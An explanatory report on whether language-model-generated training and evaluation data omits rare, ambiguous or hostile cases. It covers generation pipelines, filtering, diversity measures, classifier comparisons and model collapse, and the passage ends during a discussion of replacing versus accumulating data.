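# Does model-generated data leave out difficult and unusual cases? Evidence from training sets and evaluations

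## What synthetic data is and how rare cases drop out of it

Synthetic data is produced by a program rather than recorded from real events. The idea is older than language models. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed releasing invented census records so that researchers could study a population without seeing anyone's real answers, and engineers have trained vision systems on computer-drawn images since the 1980s. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) sorts such data into simulated benchmarks for fields like physics, real records altered to protect privacy, imitations of existing datasets, and training data invented outright. This report covers only the last two kinds, and only when they are written by a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training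 Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) also uses the term for training or test examples that a language model generates. When a model trains on its own writing, or on that of an earlier version of itself, the data is also self-generated.

Developers now use a lot of synthetic data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and some unnamed specialized models generated training data for the newer model. OpenAI uses this data partly to fill in domains, languages and tasks where data is scarce, and lists instruction following, reasoning, coding, safety and evaluation among its purposes. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the training data of Claude Opus 5 includes synthetic text and images, some of them from models Anthropic never released. Neither summary gives the synthetic share of the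 training data, and AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside evaluation, faults Anthropic for not listing the generating models. Open projects publish more detail. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 10 trillion of them synthetic.

To see what all this text might leave out, suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model that answers messages and can look up orders or issue refunds. Of the messages real customers send, 70% are clear ("Where is order 4471?"), 25% are incomplete ("it still hasn't come"), and 5% are hostile or self-contradictory, such as a demand to cancel an order and also deliver it today. The percentages are invented, but the incomplete messages are realistic enough. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator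 based on the observation that users rarely state a complex goal in one message and instead spell it out over several.

An edge case is a rare, ambiguous, badly formed or hostile situation that occurs in real use. Here, the edge cases are the 5% and the odder part of the 25%. Most edge cases lie in the tail, the low-probability part of the distribution (the full range of possible messages, each with its probability). Coverage is the share of situations met in real use that a dataset represents at all, so one self-contradictory message covers that situation, though thinly. Diversity is how much the messages in the dataset differ from one another. A thousand polite, complete questions about a thousand different products are diverse but cover none of the hostile 5%.

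### A generation pipeline, step by step

Many current methods descend from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that could continue text but could hardly follow an instruction. The usual remedy was to train the model on instructions and answers written by people, but this was expensive, and people tended to write the popular kinds of task. *Self-Instruct* had GPT-3 write most of the training material itself.

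1. **Seeds.** The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with one instruction and one worked example.
2. **Generation.** A program drew eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two model-written once some existed, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for each new instruction.
3. **Filtering.** A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Other rules removed instructions that were too long or too short, and examples that paired the same input with different outputs.
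4. **Labelling or ranking.** GPT-3's own outputs served as the correct answers, and nobody ranked them. Later pipelines often put a judge model here, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person.
5. **Training.** The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on the result, 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.
6. **The next round.** Accepted instructions went back into the pool and shaped the prompts that followed.

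Training GPT-3 on the generated data worked surprisingly well given the data's quality. One author checked 200 examples and found that 54% were valid in every part. Yet on 119 kinds of task that GPT-3 had not been trained on, its score rose from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations and private user data.

When GPT-3 wrote the input before the answer, its inputs tended to favor one label. For the task of detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues fixed this for classification tasks by having GPT-3 first list the possible labels, including "ungrammatical", and then write an input to fit each one. GPT-3 was able to write ungrammatical sentences but seldom did so unless the prompt required it.

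Wang and colleagues also listed "tail phenomena" among the method's limitations. They expected the gains to favour tasks that were common in GPT-3's original training text, and the tuned model to be brittle on uncommon instructions, but they did not measure this. In a larger loop than the one in step 6, each newly trained model writes the data for its successor. This risks model collapse, in which models lose information about the original data, starting with rare cases.

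Recent pipelines keep this basic structure but change most of the components. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), a larger model wrote questions and answers using web pages as seeds. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a pipeline that started from invented people, gave each a simulated email account, calendar and set of files, and recorded an agent using them.

### Three points of loss

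Rare cases can disappear at three points in such a pipeline.

The first is sampling too few messages. If the hostile 5% consists of a hundred kinds of message, each making up 0.05% of the traffic, a faithful sample of 1,000 messages will miss any given kind with probability $0.9995^{1000}$, or about 61%.

The second is the generator, which tends to produce likely outputs. Developers often strengthen this tendency on purpose because likely text is usually more fluent, and training towards preferred answers can strengthen it further.

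The third is the filter or judge, which removes what looks odd, and a real customer's message can look very odd.

The losses from generation and filtering multiply. Suppose a generator has learned the true proportions of each kind of message, but its sampling settings square each probability and then rescale the total to 100%. (This is a simplification, because real settings act on one token at a time.) Suppose a judge then approves 95% of the clear messages, 80% of the incomplete ones and 40% of the rest.

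| | Clear | Incomplete | Hostile or self-contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real messages | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| After generation | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.45% |
| After filtering | 90.1% | 9.7% | 0.2% |

A thousand real messages would include about fifty of the last sort, but a thousand synthetic ones include about two. No step is absurd by itself, and someone reading a few dozen of the surviving messages would probably notice nothing wrong.

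The strength of the second effect depends on the generator and the prompt, but developers encounter it often. The *K2-Horizon* team found that repeatedly asking a model for programming problems tends to yield similar ones, and that 73% of the tasks it wrote ended with "Good luck!". The team also staged tutoring dialogues between two copies of a language model, one as teacher and one as student, to show a model how a solver responds to correction. They chose problems on which the language model had earlier needed very long solutions, but the student's first attempt still passed in roughly 50 to 80% of the dialogues. The median dialogue contained only one student turn, so it included no correction. Setting the teacher to reason less produced more back-and-forth, but the team did not check whether the extra turns came from real student mistakes or from the teacher failing to recognize correct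 answers.

Filtering also changes which cases remain in a synthetic dataset. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes rules for discarding agent runs that fail the task, contain malformed tool calls or lack a proper ending. *KARL* (2026), which describes agents trained to answer questions from document collections, filters synthetic questions by how often trial solutions succeed, then uses a second model to inspect those that pass. Such filters are sensible, given that 46% of the examples in the Self-Instruct sample were flawed. But in the shop, a rule against failed tasks would disproportionately remove cases where nobody can fulfil the customer's request.

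Even a filter that looks neutral can remove far more of some subjects than others. *K2-Horizon* dropped mathematical solutions that ran past a length limit. Questions about whether a large number is prime, or what its prime factors are, accounted for 4% of the problems but 59% of the over-long solutions from one generator and 70% from the other. Losing some of those probably did little harm, since the team thought it had too many formulaic problems anyway.

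For most of its synthetic pre-training data, the team did not compare mathematical answers with reference solutions or run the generated code. It argued that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of useful tokens and that strict filtering would reduce diversity. That argument suits the first, broad stage of training better than the training of a customer-service agent, where one wrong refund policy in the data could do real damage.

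### Asking for rare cases

The loss is not inevitable, because a designer can ask for rare cases and get more of them than occur in the real world. A prompt that asks for a self-contradictory message will usually produce one, and the shop could build a dataset in which half the customers are hostile. Offenhuber distinguishes representing cases in their true proportions from covering every variation, however rare. Unrealistic data can be better than realistic data for the second aim. For instance, researchers have generated images of rare brain tumours because hospitals do not have enough real images to train a detector.

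*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and its university partners, describes SYNTH, a synthetic text corpus grown from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The team had rotated the instructions given to a single large model, but this produced a narrow set of phrasings. They therefore trained a separate model to write queries to specification, with the type of question, kind of user, style and other features chosen at random for each query. They also fixed the share of queries that call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge at 20%, because they argue that a model trained only on confident answers would learn to answer everything confidently.

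Asking for harder material can also improve the trained model. *Autodata* (2026) trained one copy of a small model on 1,300 examples from a descendant of Self-Instruct, and a second copy on harder examples from a pipeline run by an AI agent. On the harder of two test sets, the untrained model averaged 0.366, the first copy 0.500 and the second 0.632. The second copy also did better on the easier test. The result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about real users, because both test sets came from the same generators as the training data and hard examples are not necessarily rare.

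All of these remedies depend on someone thinking of the case. If a designer lists hostile customers, the data will include them, but it will still lack the customer who pastes in half of another shop's receipt unless the list includes something like that.

### Training on preferences

In Self-Instruct, the model learned to imitate answers. Much of the training that shapes a model's tone and safety instead uses comparisons between answers, and models now help write those comparisons.

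Preference data consists of pairs of answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. To "it still hasn't come", one reply might guess which order the customer means and another might ask for the order number; a rater marks the second. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on many such pairs, so that it gives any answer a score in line with the raters' choices. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, writes the goal as

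$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without it, the model could wander off into strange text that happens to score well.

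Direct preference optimization has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of the frozen copy.

Either way, the raters can be models instead of people. Song describes a shift towards judge models, which are cheaper but have biases such as favouring longer answers, the first of two answers, or text from their own model family. Human raters have a typicality bias, which means they tend to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. Song also points out that this kind of training acts only on sampled answers. If neither reply in a pair asks for the order number, choosing between them cannot teach the model to ask for it.

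### Measuring diversity

Developers know that generators repeat themselves, so they measure repetition. The simplest measure counts distinct words, or distinct short sequences of words, as a share of the total. Overlap measures, such as ROUGE-L, compare items in pairs. *K2-Horizon* reports that programming tasks built on the same concept shared only 1% of their five-word sequences on average. Embedding distance is meant to capture similarity in meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the average distance between the lists is the score. *K2-Horizon* also used file compression, since repetitive text shrinks more, and found that the output of its final pipelines was close to natural web text and code by this measure.

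These measures are good for catching a generator that repeats itself, but they do not measure coverage. Coverage depends on what real customers send, whereas these measures compare the items in a dataset with one another or with human text in general. The thousand polite questions about a thousand products would score well on all of them. Many hostile messages look alike, so adding fifty of them could lower the diversity score while improving coverage.

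Similarity filters can even reduce coverage. For example, "Cancel my order for the blue kettle and refund my card today" is an ordinary request, while "Cancel my order for the blue kettle and deliver it today" contradicts itself. They have twelve and eleven words and share nine in the same order, for a ROUGE-L score of 0.78. At Self-Instruct's threshold of 0.7, the filter would drop whichever came second, which would usually be the contradictory one because ordinary requests are more common.

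Measuring coverage takes an outside reference, such as a log of real messages sorted by situation. Comparing the synthetic set with real data as a whole can miss the loss of a rare category. If the synthetic messages match the real ones except that clear messages have replaced the hostile 5%, the two distributions still overlap by 95%. Lago and colleagues raise a related objection, that whole-set comparisons treat a dataset as one block and ignore what each example does during training. They instead track a model as it learns and record, for each example, the model's confidence in the right answer and how much that confidence varies.

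## Labelled examples written by a model, compared with human ones

A classifier is a model that gives each text one label from a fixed list. The shop might use one to send messages to its refunds, delivery or complaints desk. Training it takes a few hundred or a few thousand labelled messages, which a developer can get from a language model in an afternoon by naming each label and asking for messages that fit. The language model writes only one round of messages, and the classifier produces no text for another model to learn from, so if unusual messages are missing, the cause must lie in the generator, the prompt or the filter.

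### Asking for variety by name

In 2023, prompts for generating labelled examples usually gave the label and little else. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) compared data generated this way with real New York Times articles, Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and Stack Exchange questions, with 23 to 50 topics in each collection. For the newspaper, the prompt told ChatGPT to write an item on a given topic as if it were a news writer. A separate classifier then predicted where each generated item took place, placing 68% in North America and 0.69% in Africa.

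A New York newspaper writes a lot about North America, so those percentages alone don't show how much ChatGPT's articles differ from the real ones. The examples for the topic "federal budget" show the difference more clearly. ChatGPT's items all began with the government in Washington presenting or passing a budget. The real articles included one about an emergency manager asking Detroit's creditors to accept a small fraction of what they were owed, and one about the Postal Service asking Congress to let it run its own health plan. Both are labelled "federal budget", but few people would think of either if asked for a typical budget story.

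To remedy this, Yu and colleagues varied the prompt. ChatGPT suggested attributes of a news item, such as subtopic, location, style and length, and people picked the useful ones. A program then filled in a random combination for each request. Classifiers trained on the resulting items did better than those trained on the simple-prompt items, and they matched the simple method's performance with 5% of its spending on ChatGPT. The generated items still had a much smaller vocabulary than the real texts.

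One step in this method probably removed unusual cases. The program dropped any subtopic that also suited a neighbouring label. For example, trade tariffs and their effect on manufacturers could belong under "economy" or "international business". This makes the labels less ambiguous, but some real articles cover two topics, and a classifier trained without such articles may label them unreliably.

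### Easy, ambiguous and hard examples

Counting locations only catches a bias that someone thought to look for. The confidence and variability scores that Lago and colleagues used are more general. Swabha Swayamdipta and others had developed them in 2020 for human-written data. Lago and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each dataset and computed both scores from $p_t(y\mid x)$, the probability that it gave to the correct label $y$ of example $x$ at each of $T$ points during training:

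$$\gamma = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y\mid x), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(p_t(y\mid x)-\gamma\bigr)^2}$$

They also recorded correctness, meaning how often the model's top prediction was right. Three invented messages to the shop show how the sorting works.

| Message and its label | Probability of that label over time | Confidence | Variability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
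| "I want my money back" (refund) | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Easy |
| "Still not here, I'm done waiting" (refund) | 0.40, 0.80, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.21 | Ambiguous |
| "Wonderful service as always" (complaint) | 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Hard |

The last message could be sarcastic or mislabelled. The numbers look the same either way, which matters for the results below.

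Lago and colleagues used six open models to write the synthetic examples: Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B. The examples covered four tasks: rating a sentence from a film review on a five-step scale, naming the emotions in a tweet, tagging each word's part of speech, and parsing, which means linking each word to the word it depends on. They tried four prompts for each task. The first gave only instructions, the second added two real examples, and the third showed real examples of all three types. The fourth also showed all three types but asked for ambiguous examples. After removing near-duplicates, they made each synthetic set the same size as the human one.

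Most of the synthetic sets of film reviews and tweets were easier to learn than the human ones, which fits the suspicion that models write typical cases. The largest Gemma model's tweets had no hard region, but its film reviews had easy, ambiguous and hard regions much like those in the human reviews.

In parsing, the synthetic sets were far harder than the human one, and Gemma's had no easy region. The sentences were ordinary, such as "The children happily built a magnificent sandcastle on the beach." The difficulty seems to have come from the grammatical links that the models supplied, since about 28% needed structural repairs to form a valid tree. Lago and colleagues interpret the missing easy region as a sign of poor data, so a hard example in a synthetic set is not necessarily rare or interesting.

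The choice of prompt had no consistent effect. Asking for ambiguous film reviews raised their variability for five of the six generators, but only by 0.10 to 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no shift and 1 means a complete shift. The same request for tweets raised variability for some generators and lowered it for others. But this request was vaguer than the instructions that builders of safety filters write to generate near-misses and attacks.

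To see whether the differences mattered, Lago and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each set and tested it on human-written examples. The table shows the best result from any combination of generator and prompt, which slightly overstates how well the synthetic data performs.

| Task | Score after human data | Best score after synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review ratings | 58.1 | 44.1 |
| Emotions in tweets | 59.0 | 43.5 |
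| Parts of speech | 93.0 | 83.9 |
| Parsing | 93.2 | 36.2 |

Part of the lead for human data comes from testing on the same collection that data was drawn from. When the film-review classifiers were tested on Yelp reviews instead, the one trained on human data scored 57.1 and the best one trained on synthetic data scored 53.9. All the generators were small by current standards, and a stronger model would presumably make fewer labelling mistakes.

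Another experiment complicates the idea that synthetic data lacks hard cases. Lago and colleagues trained classifiers on only the easiest third of each film-review set. With human reviews, the score fell slightly, from 58.1 to 56.5. With four of the synthetic sets, scores fell from between 38 and 43 to between 18 and 39. Some of those runs scored about what a classifier would get by giving every review the same rating, so unstable training may explain part of the drop. Training on the hardest third of the human reviews also gave a low score, 33.2. A classifier seems to learn more from an easy human review than from an easy synthetic one, and adding difficulty for its own sake would not close that gap.

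### When synthetic examples win

Human examples don't always produce better classifiers. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, worked with software requirements, the written statements of what a program must do, for which public labelled collections are small. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, write 500 examples per label for four tasks, and trained BERT, the model on which RoBERTa was based, on those alone. For comparison, they trained it on 70% of the real examples, then tested both versions on the other 30%. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

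| Task | Real examples in total | F1 after real data | F1 after best synthetic set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of six defects a requirement has | 131 | 37.2 | 52.6 | +15.4 |
| Security-related or not | 510 | 68.5 | 76.3 | +7.8 |
| About quality or not | 956 | 68.8 | 60.9 | −7.9 |
| Functional or not | 956 | 84.5 | 75.0 | −9.5 |

These results are compatible if two different things limit a classifier. As a rough model, suppose its error is

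$$E_{\text{real}}(n) = e + s(n), \qquad E_{\text{syn}}(m) = e + s(m) + d$$

where $e$ is the error that remains with unlimited real data and $s$ is the extra error from having too few examples, which shrinks as the number grows. The last term, $d$, is the cost of training on examples that differ from real ones. Writing more examples of the same kind doesn't reduce $d$. Synthetic data therefore wins when $s(n) - s(m)$ is larger than $d$.

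The defects task had about 92 real examples (70% of 131), spread unevenly over six labels, and 3,000 synthetic ones, split equally among them. Some defects must have had very few real examples, so even stereotyped synthetic ones could help. The functional task had about 670 real examples for two labels, and 1,000 synthetic ones. The shortage was much milder there, so the mismatch between synthetic and real examples could outweigh it.

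That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The tasks differ in more than size, and El-Hajjami and Salinesi did not vary the number of real examples within one task. The defects test also had only about 39 examples, and the table shows the result for whichever synthetic set did best on the test. On the other hand, the real training examples had an advantage because they came from the same collections as the test examples. El-Hajjami and Salinesi regard balance and size as benefits of the method and did not control for them. That is reasonable for someone who needs a working classifier, but it means the comparison doesn't show whether one synthetic example is as useful as one real example.

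A comparison at equal size suggests that model-written examples are usually less useful for training than human-written ones. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built seven synthetic sets of increasing diversity for each of two tasks, answering questions about long texts and completing short stories. Each set had roughly 30,000 examples, about as many as the real one. They trained models of 124 million to 8 billion parameters on these sets and tested them on real examples. More diverse sets gave better results, but none matched the real data.

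The most varied stories were also statistically the furthest from the real ones. When Zhu and colleagues mixed synthetic examples into a small real dataset, moderately diverse examples helped, but highly diverse ones did harm.

El-Hajjami and Salinesi ran into a similar problem when they used an automatic search to find prompts that produced more varied requirements. The search reduced repeated phrasing on all four tasks. It raised the F1 score by 32.5 points on the functional task but lowered it by 7.8 on the defects task. A much simpler change, asking for twenty examples per prompt instead of one, raised F1 on every task, by between 6 and 43.8 points, because the model's earlier examples were in context and it could avoid repeating them.

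### Repetition within one large run

A prompt can hold only so many examples, so large datasets take many separate requests. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) studied the effect of this by asking GPT-5 mini for five ideas at a time, 200 times, and clearing the conversation after each batch. Three separate runs covered sustainable packaging concepts, creative writing prompts, and exam questions in introductory biology and computer science.

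The model handles each request without seeing its earlier ideas, so it has no way to avoid them. If a concept has a 1% chance of appearing each time the model writes an idea, the probability that it appears at least once in the first 250 ideas is $1-0.99^{250}$, or about 92%, and almost every later appearance is a repeat. For a concept with a 0.01% chance, the probability is 2.5%. Repeats become more common as the run goes on because the model keeps drawing from the same distribution and most of the common concepts have already appeared.

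Lingo and Chhajer used embeddings to measure how often later ideas repeated earlier ones. They counted an idea from the last 50 batches as a repeat if its similarity to any idea from the first 50 was above 0.85. The repeat rate was 4% for packaging ideas, 8.4% for writing prompts and 34% for exam questions. These figures depend heavily on the embedding model. With a different model and the same threshold, the rate for the same packaging ideas was 0.8%.

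Their remedy has three parts:

- **A test for obviousness.** The model estimates how likely another language model would be to suggest the same idea, and a program discards any idea rated at 10% or more.
- **A memory.** The program compares each new idea with all the accepted ones and rejects it if the similarity is above 0.85.
- **A changing prompt.** Each request lists recent ideas, overused themes and neglected categories. It also gives one of four instructions in turn, such as to reverse an assumption behind earlier ideas or to design packaging that costs nothing.

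The full method brought the repeat rate to zero in all three runs. The memory alone also did this in the packaging run, as expected, because it uses the same threshold that defines a repeat. The changing prompt adds breadth. In the packaging run, the full method produced 18 clusters of related ideas, compared with 9 for the memory alone. Ordinary prompting produced 2, 14 and 17 clusters in three runs, so a single comparison can mislead. With a finer definition of a cluster, ordinary prompting came out ahead.

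The test for obviousness is the least convincing part. Of 1,000 packaging ideas from ordinary prompting, the model rated 852 as too obvious, but 826 of those were not close copies of anything earlier. Its ratings barely correlated with how central an idea was among the others. A filter like this may remove ordinary ideas that a dataset needs.

Removing repeats can also leave too little to train on. Lingo and Chhajer trained classifiers to predict an idea's category. The full method doubled the F1 score on packaging from 15.2 to 30.5. The score on exam questions fell from 33.2 to 1.2, because only 197 training examples had a category large enough to use. Loosening the similarity threshold to 0.90 and keeping the five largest categories raised it to 44.9. The test examples came from the same synthetic sets as the training examples, so these scores don't measure whether the ideas resemble what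 people would write.

Lago and colleagues found the same repetition in their study. To get a dataset of the right size after removing near-duplicates, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many examples as they kept.

### Tracing a stock story to its training data

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, traced a frequently repeated idea to the training data, which can't be done from repeat rates alone. They asked Olmo 3 7B, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 5,000 stories each, with requests as open as "Write a story". Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations such as keeper and clockmaker, and "lighthouse", which appeared in just over half.

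The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo 3 model, so Hamilton and Mimno could count the same words there. They looked at data from pre-training, in which the model learns from billions of mostly human-written documents, and from post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give preferred answers.

| Source | "Elara" per million words | "Lighthouse" per million words |
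|---|---|---|
| Contemporary English novels | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in the pre-training data | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in the post-training data | 108 | 10.1 |
| Stories written by Olmo 3 7B | 6,626 | 1,959 |

The post-training data included 78,958 stories, and 3,053 of them, about 4%, contained at least one of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the example answers the model learns to imitate, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

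Hamilton and Mimno don't say who wrote the 3,053 stories, but models almost certainly wrote most of them. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, DeepSeek R1 wrote the example answers to chat requests, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote the example answers to requests with precise instructions. In the preference data, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers, which Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B wrote. The example and preference data together account for nearly nine in ten of the stock stories. Many of the requests came from real users, and some may have included story text of their own. It is less clear who wrote the reinforcement-learning stories.

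Judging by the word counts, the prototype seems to have grown in two steps. "Elara" was about 90 times as common in the post-training fiction as in the pre-training fiction, probably because of the habits of the models that wrote it, and about 60 times as common again in Olmo's own stories. "Lighthouse" only doubled in the post-training fiction, which would have given someone checking for overused themes little reason to worry, but it became nearly 200 times as common in Olmo's stories.

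Some of that second jump may come from the requests. Many of the training stories are fan fiction about particular shows, games and cartoons, whereas the test requests were open-ended. If the stock words are concentrated in answers to open-ended requests, their share there could be far above 4%, and Olmo's output would match its training data more closely than the totals suggest. However, Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts. They suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. A general preference for familiar answers, which can lead to mode collapse, might have the same effect. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain Olmo without the 3,053 stories, so the tracing identifies a possible source of the pattern but does not show that those stories caused it.

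Banning stock words does little to reduce repetition. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. When they banned the overused names, the models overused others instead, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. A much more effective method was to have the model write the story with blanks for the names and then propose several sets of names, from which a program favoured those that had appeared least often. The chance that two characters picked at random shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, and the names stayed nearly as realistic as before. The method changes only the names, so other repeated details, such as lighthouses, would remain.

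## Language models retrained on their own text

The models that wrote Olmo 3's training examples probably passed on their tendency to name characters Elara. If Olmo 3 then wrote the training data for its successor, and that model for the next, such tendencies could grow with every round, and anything the first model seldom wrote might disappear. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied chains of this kind in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024; first posted in 2023), which introduced the term model collapse. They distinguished an early stage, in which models lose information about the tails of the original data, from a late stage, in which the output bears little resemblance to that data and often has much less variety.

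### The original experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They repeated this process until nine successive models had trained on synthetic text, and ran the whole sequence five times with different random seeds.

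They tested every model on real Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 34 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125M scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles.

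In one version of the experiment, the researchers kept none of the original text after the first round. Perplexity rose, apparently by 20 to 28 points, though the paper's wording is ambiguous. In the other version, they mixed a random 10% of the original text into each round, and average perplexity stayed between roughly 32 and 42. The second version also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping original text. "Collapse" is a strong word for these results, since even the worst chain of retrained models still predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125M had before fine-tuning.

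To measure the effect on rare cases more directly, Shumailov and colleagues had the first model, which was trained on real articles, score the text that its successors wrote. Later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, and also more text that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits sorted by tail colour. The later models therefore drifted towards typical text while adding new errors, and those errors do not replace the unusual text in the original articles.

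The method for generating text probably caused some of the narrowing. The researchers used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial continuations at each step (five in this case) and so favours likely text even before any retraining. But the prompts came from the original articles, which should have kept the output closer to real text than if the models had written without prompts. To test whether repeated phrases were the cause, the researchers also penalized repetition. Perplexity doubled, and the models remained at least as prone to collapse.

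### How chance alone removes rare cases

Shumailov and colleagues list three sources of error that build up over rounds of retraining: a finite sample, a model too simple for the data, and an imperfect learning procedure. The finite sample alone is enough to lose rare cases, even if the generator has no bias.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the shop's messages includes half of another shop's receipt. A perfectly faithful generator writes 10,000 synthetic messages. The probability that none of them includes such a receipt is

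$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

If the next model learns only the frequencies in that dataset, it gives the missing case a probability of zero, so neither it nor its successors will ever produce that case. A case that survives the first round can still disappear later, because its count varies by chance and can reach zero.

| Expected appearances in the first dataset | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 10 rounds |
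|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never |

These probabilities depend on the expected count, so for the same expected count they are much the same in a dataset of 10,000 messages and one of 10 billion. A larger dataset makes any particular case less likely to be left out, because it raises that case's expected count, but there will usually be some rarer case that is expected only once.

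The loss would not show up in an average over many such chains. After ten rounds, the receipt messages have vanished from 84% of chains. In the other 16% they are, on average, about six times as common as they should be, so the average frequency across all chains is still exactly one in 10,000. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single chain, since nobody trains a large language model hundreds of times and uses the average.

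The same thing happens to data that varies continuously. Take a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), draw 100 samples, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw 100 samples from that, and so on. Maximum likelihood, a standard method of fitting, chooses the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. It measures the spread around the samples' own mean, which always lies a little closer to them than the true mean does, so its estimate of the variance is 1% too low on average. After 100 rounds the expected variance is

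$$\left(\frac{99}{100}\right)^{100} \approx 0.37$$

of the original. A typical chain does worse than this. The median is about 13%, because a few lucky chains keep much more and pull up the average. Even at 37%, the tails are nearly gone. A value more than three standard deviations from the mean starts with a probability of about 1 in 370, and if the mean has not moved, that falls to about 1 in 1.4 million.

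Correcting the 1% bias doesn't stop the variance from shrinking. Shumailov and colleagues' Gaussian theorem uses the corrected estimate and proves that the variance of any single chain still eventually shrinks to zero, even though the expected variance never changes. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulated one chain with accurate estimates and another with noise added to them, and the tails disappeared much sooner in the noisy chain.

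*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that many fears about model collapse are exaggerated, calculates how many rounds of retraining the frequency-counting model would go through before only one kind of item was left. The expected number grows in proportion to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. For the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, that would allow trillions of models before anyone noticed. This is reassuring about total collapse, but the same model can lose the rarest cases within ten rounds, whatever the size of the dataset.

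Unlike a table of frequencies, however, a language model can give some probability to a combination that is missing from its training data. If the data has no example of a customer pasting in half a receipt, it probably still has examples of customers and receipts. Each round of retraining may also start from a pre-trained model whose original data covered such things. The calculations prove that a chain can lose rare cases even when the generator is unbiased, but they can't predict how fast a large network would lose them.

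### Replacement and accumulation

All of these chains discard the old data in each round, which is called replacement. A developer could instead keep the old data and add the synthetic data to it, which is called accumulation. If the shop keeps its original log of 10,000 messages and adds 10,000 synthetic ones per round, a receipt message in the log stays in the training set, but its share can shrink. If the first synthetic batch contains no such message, the share falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

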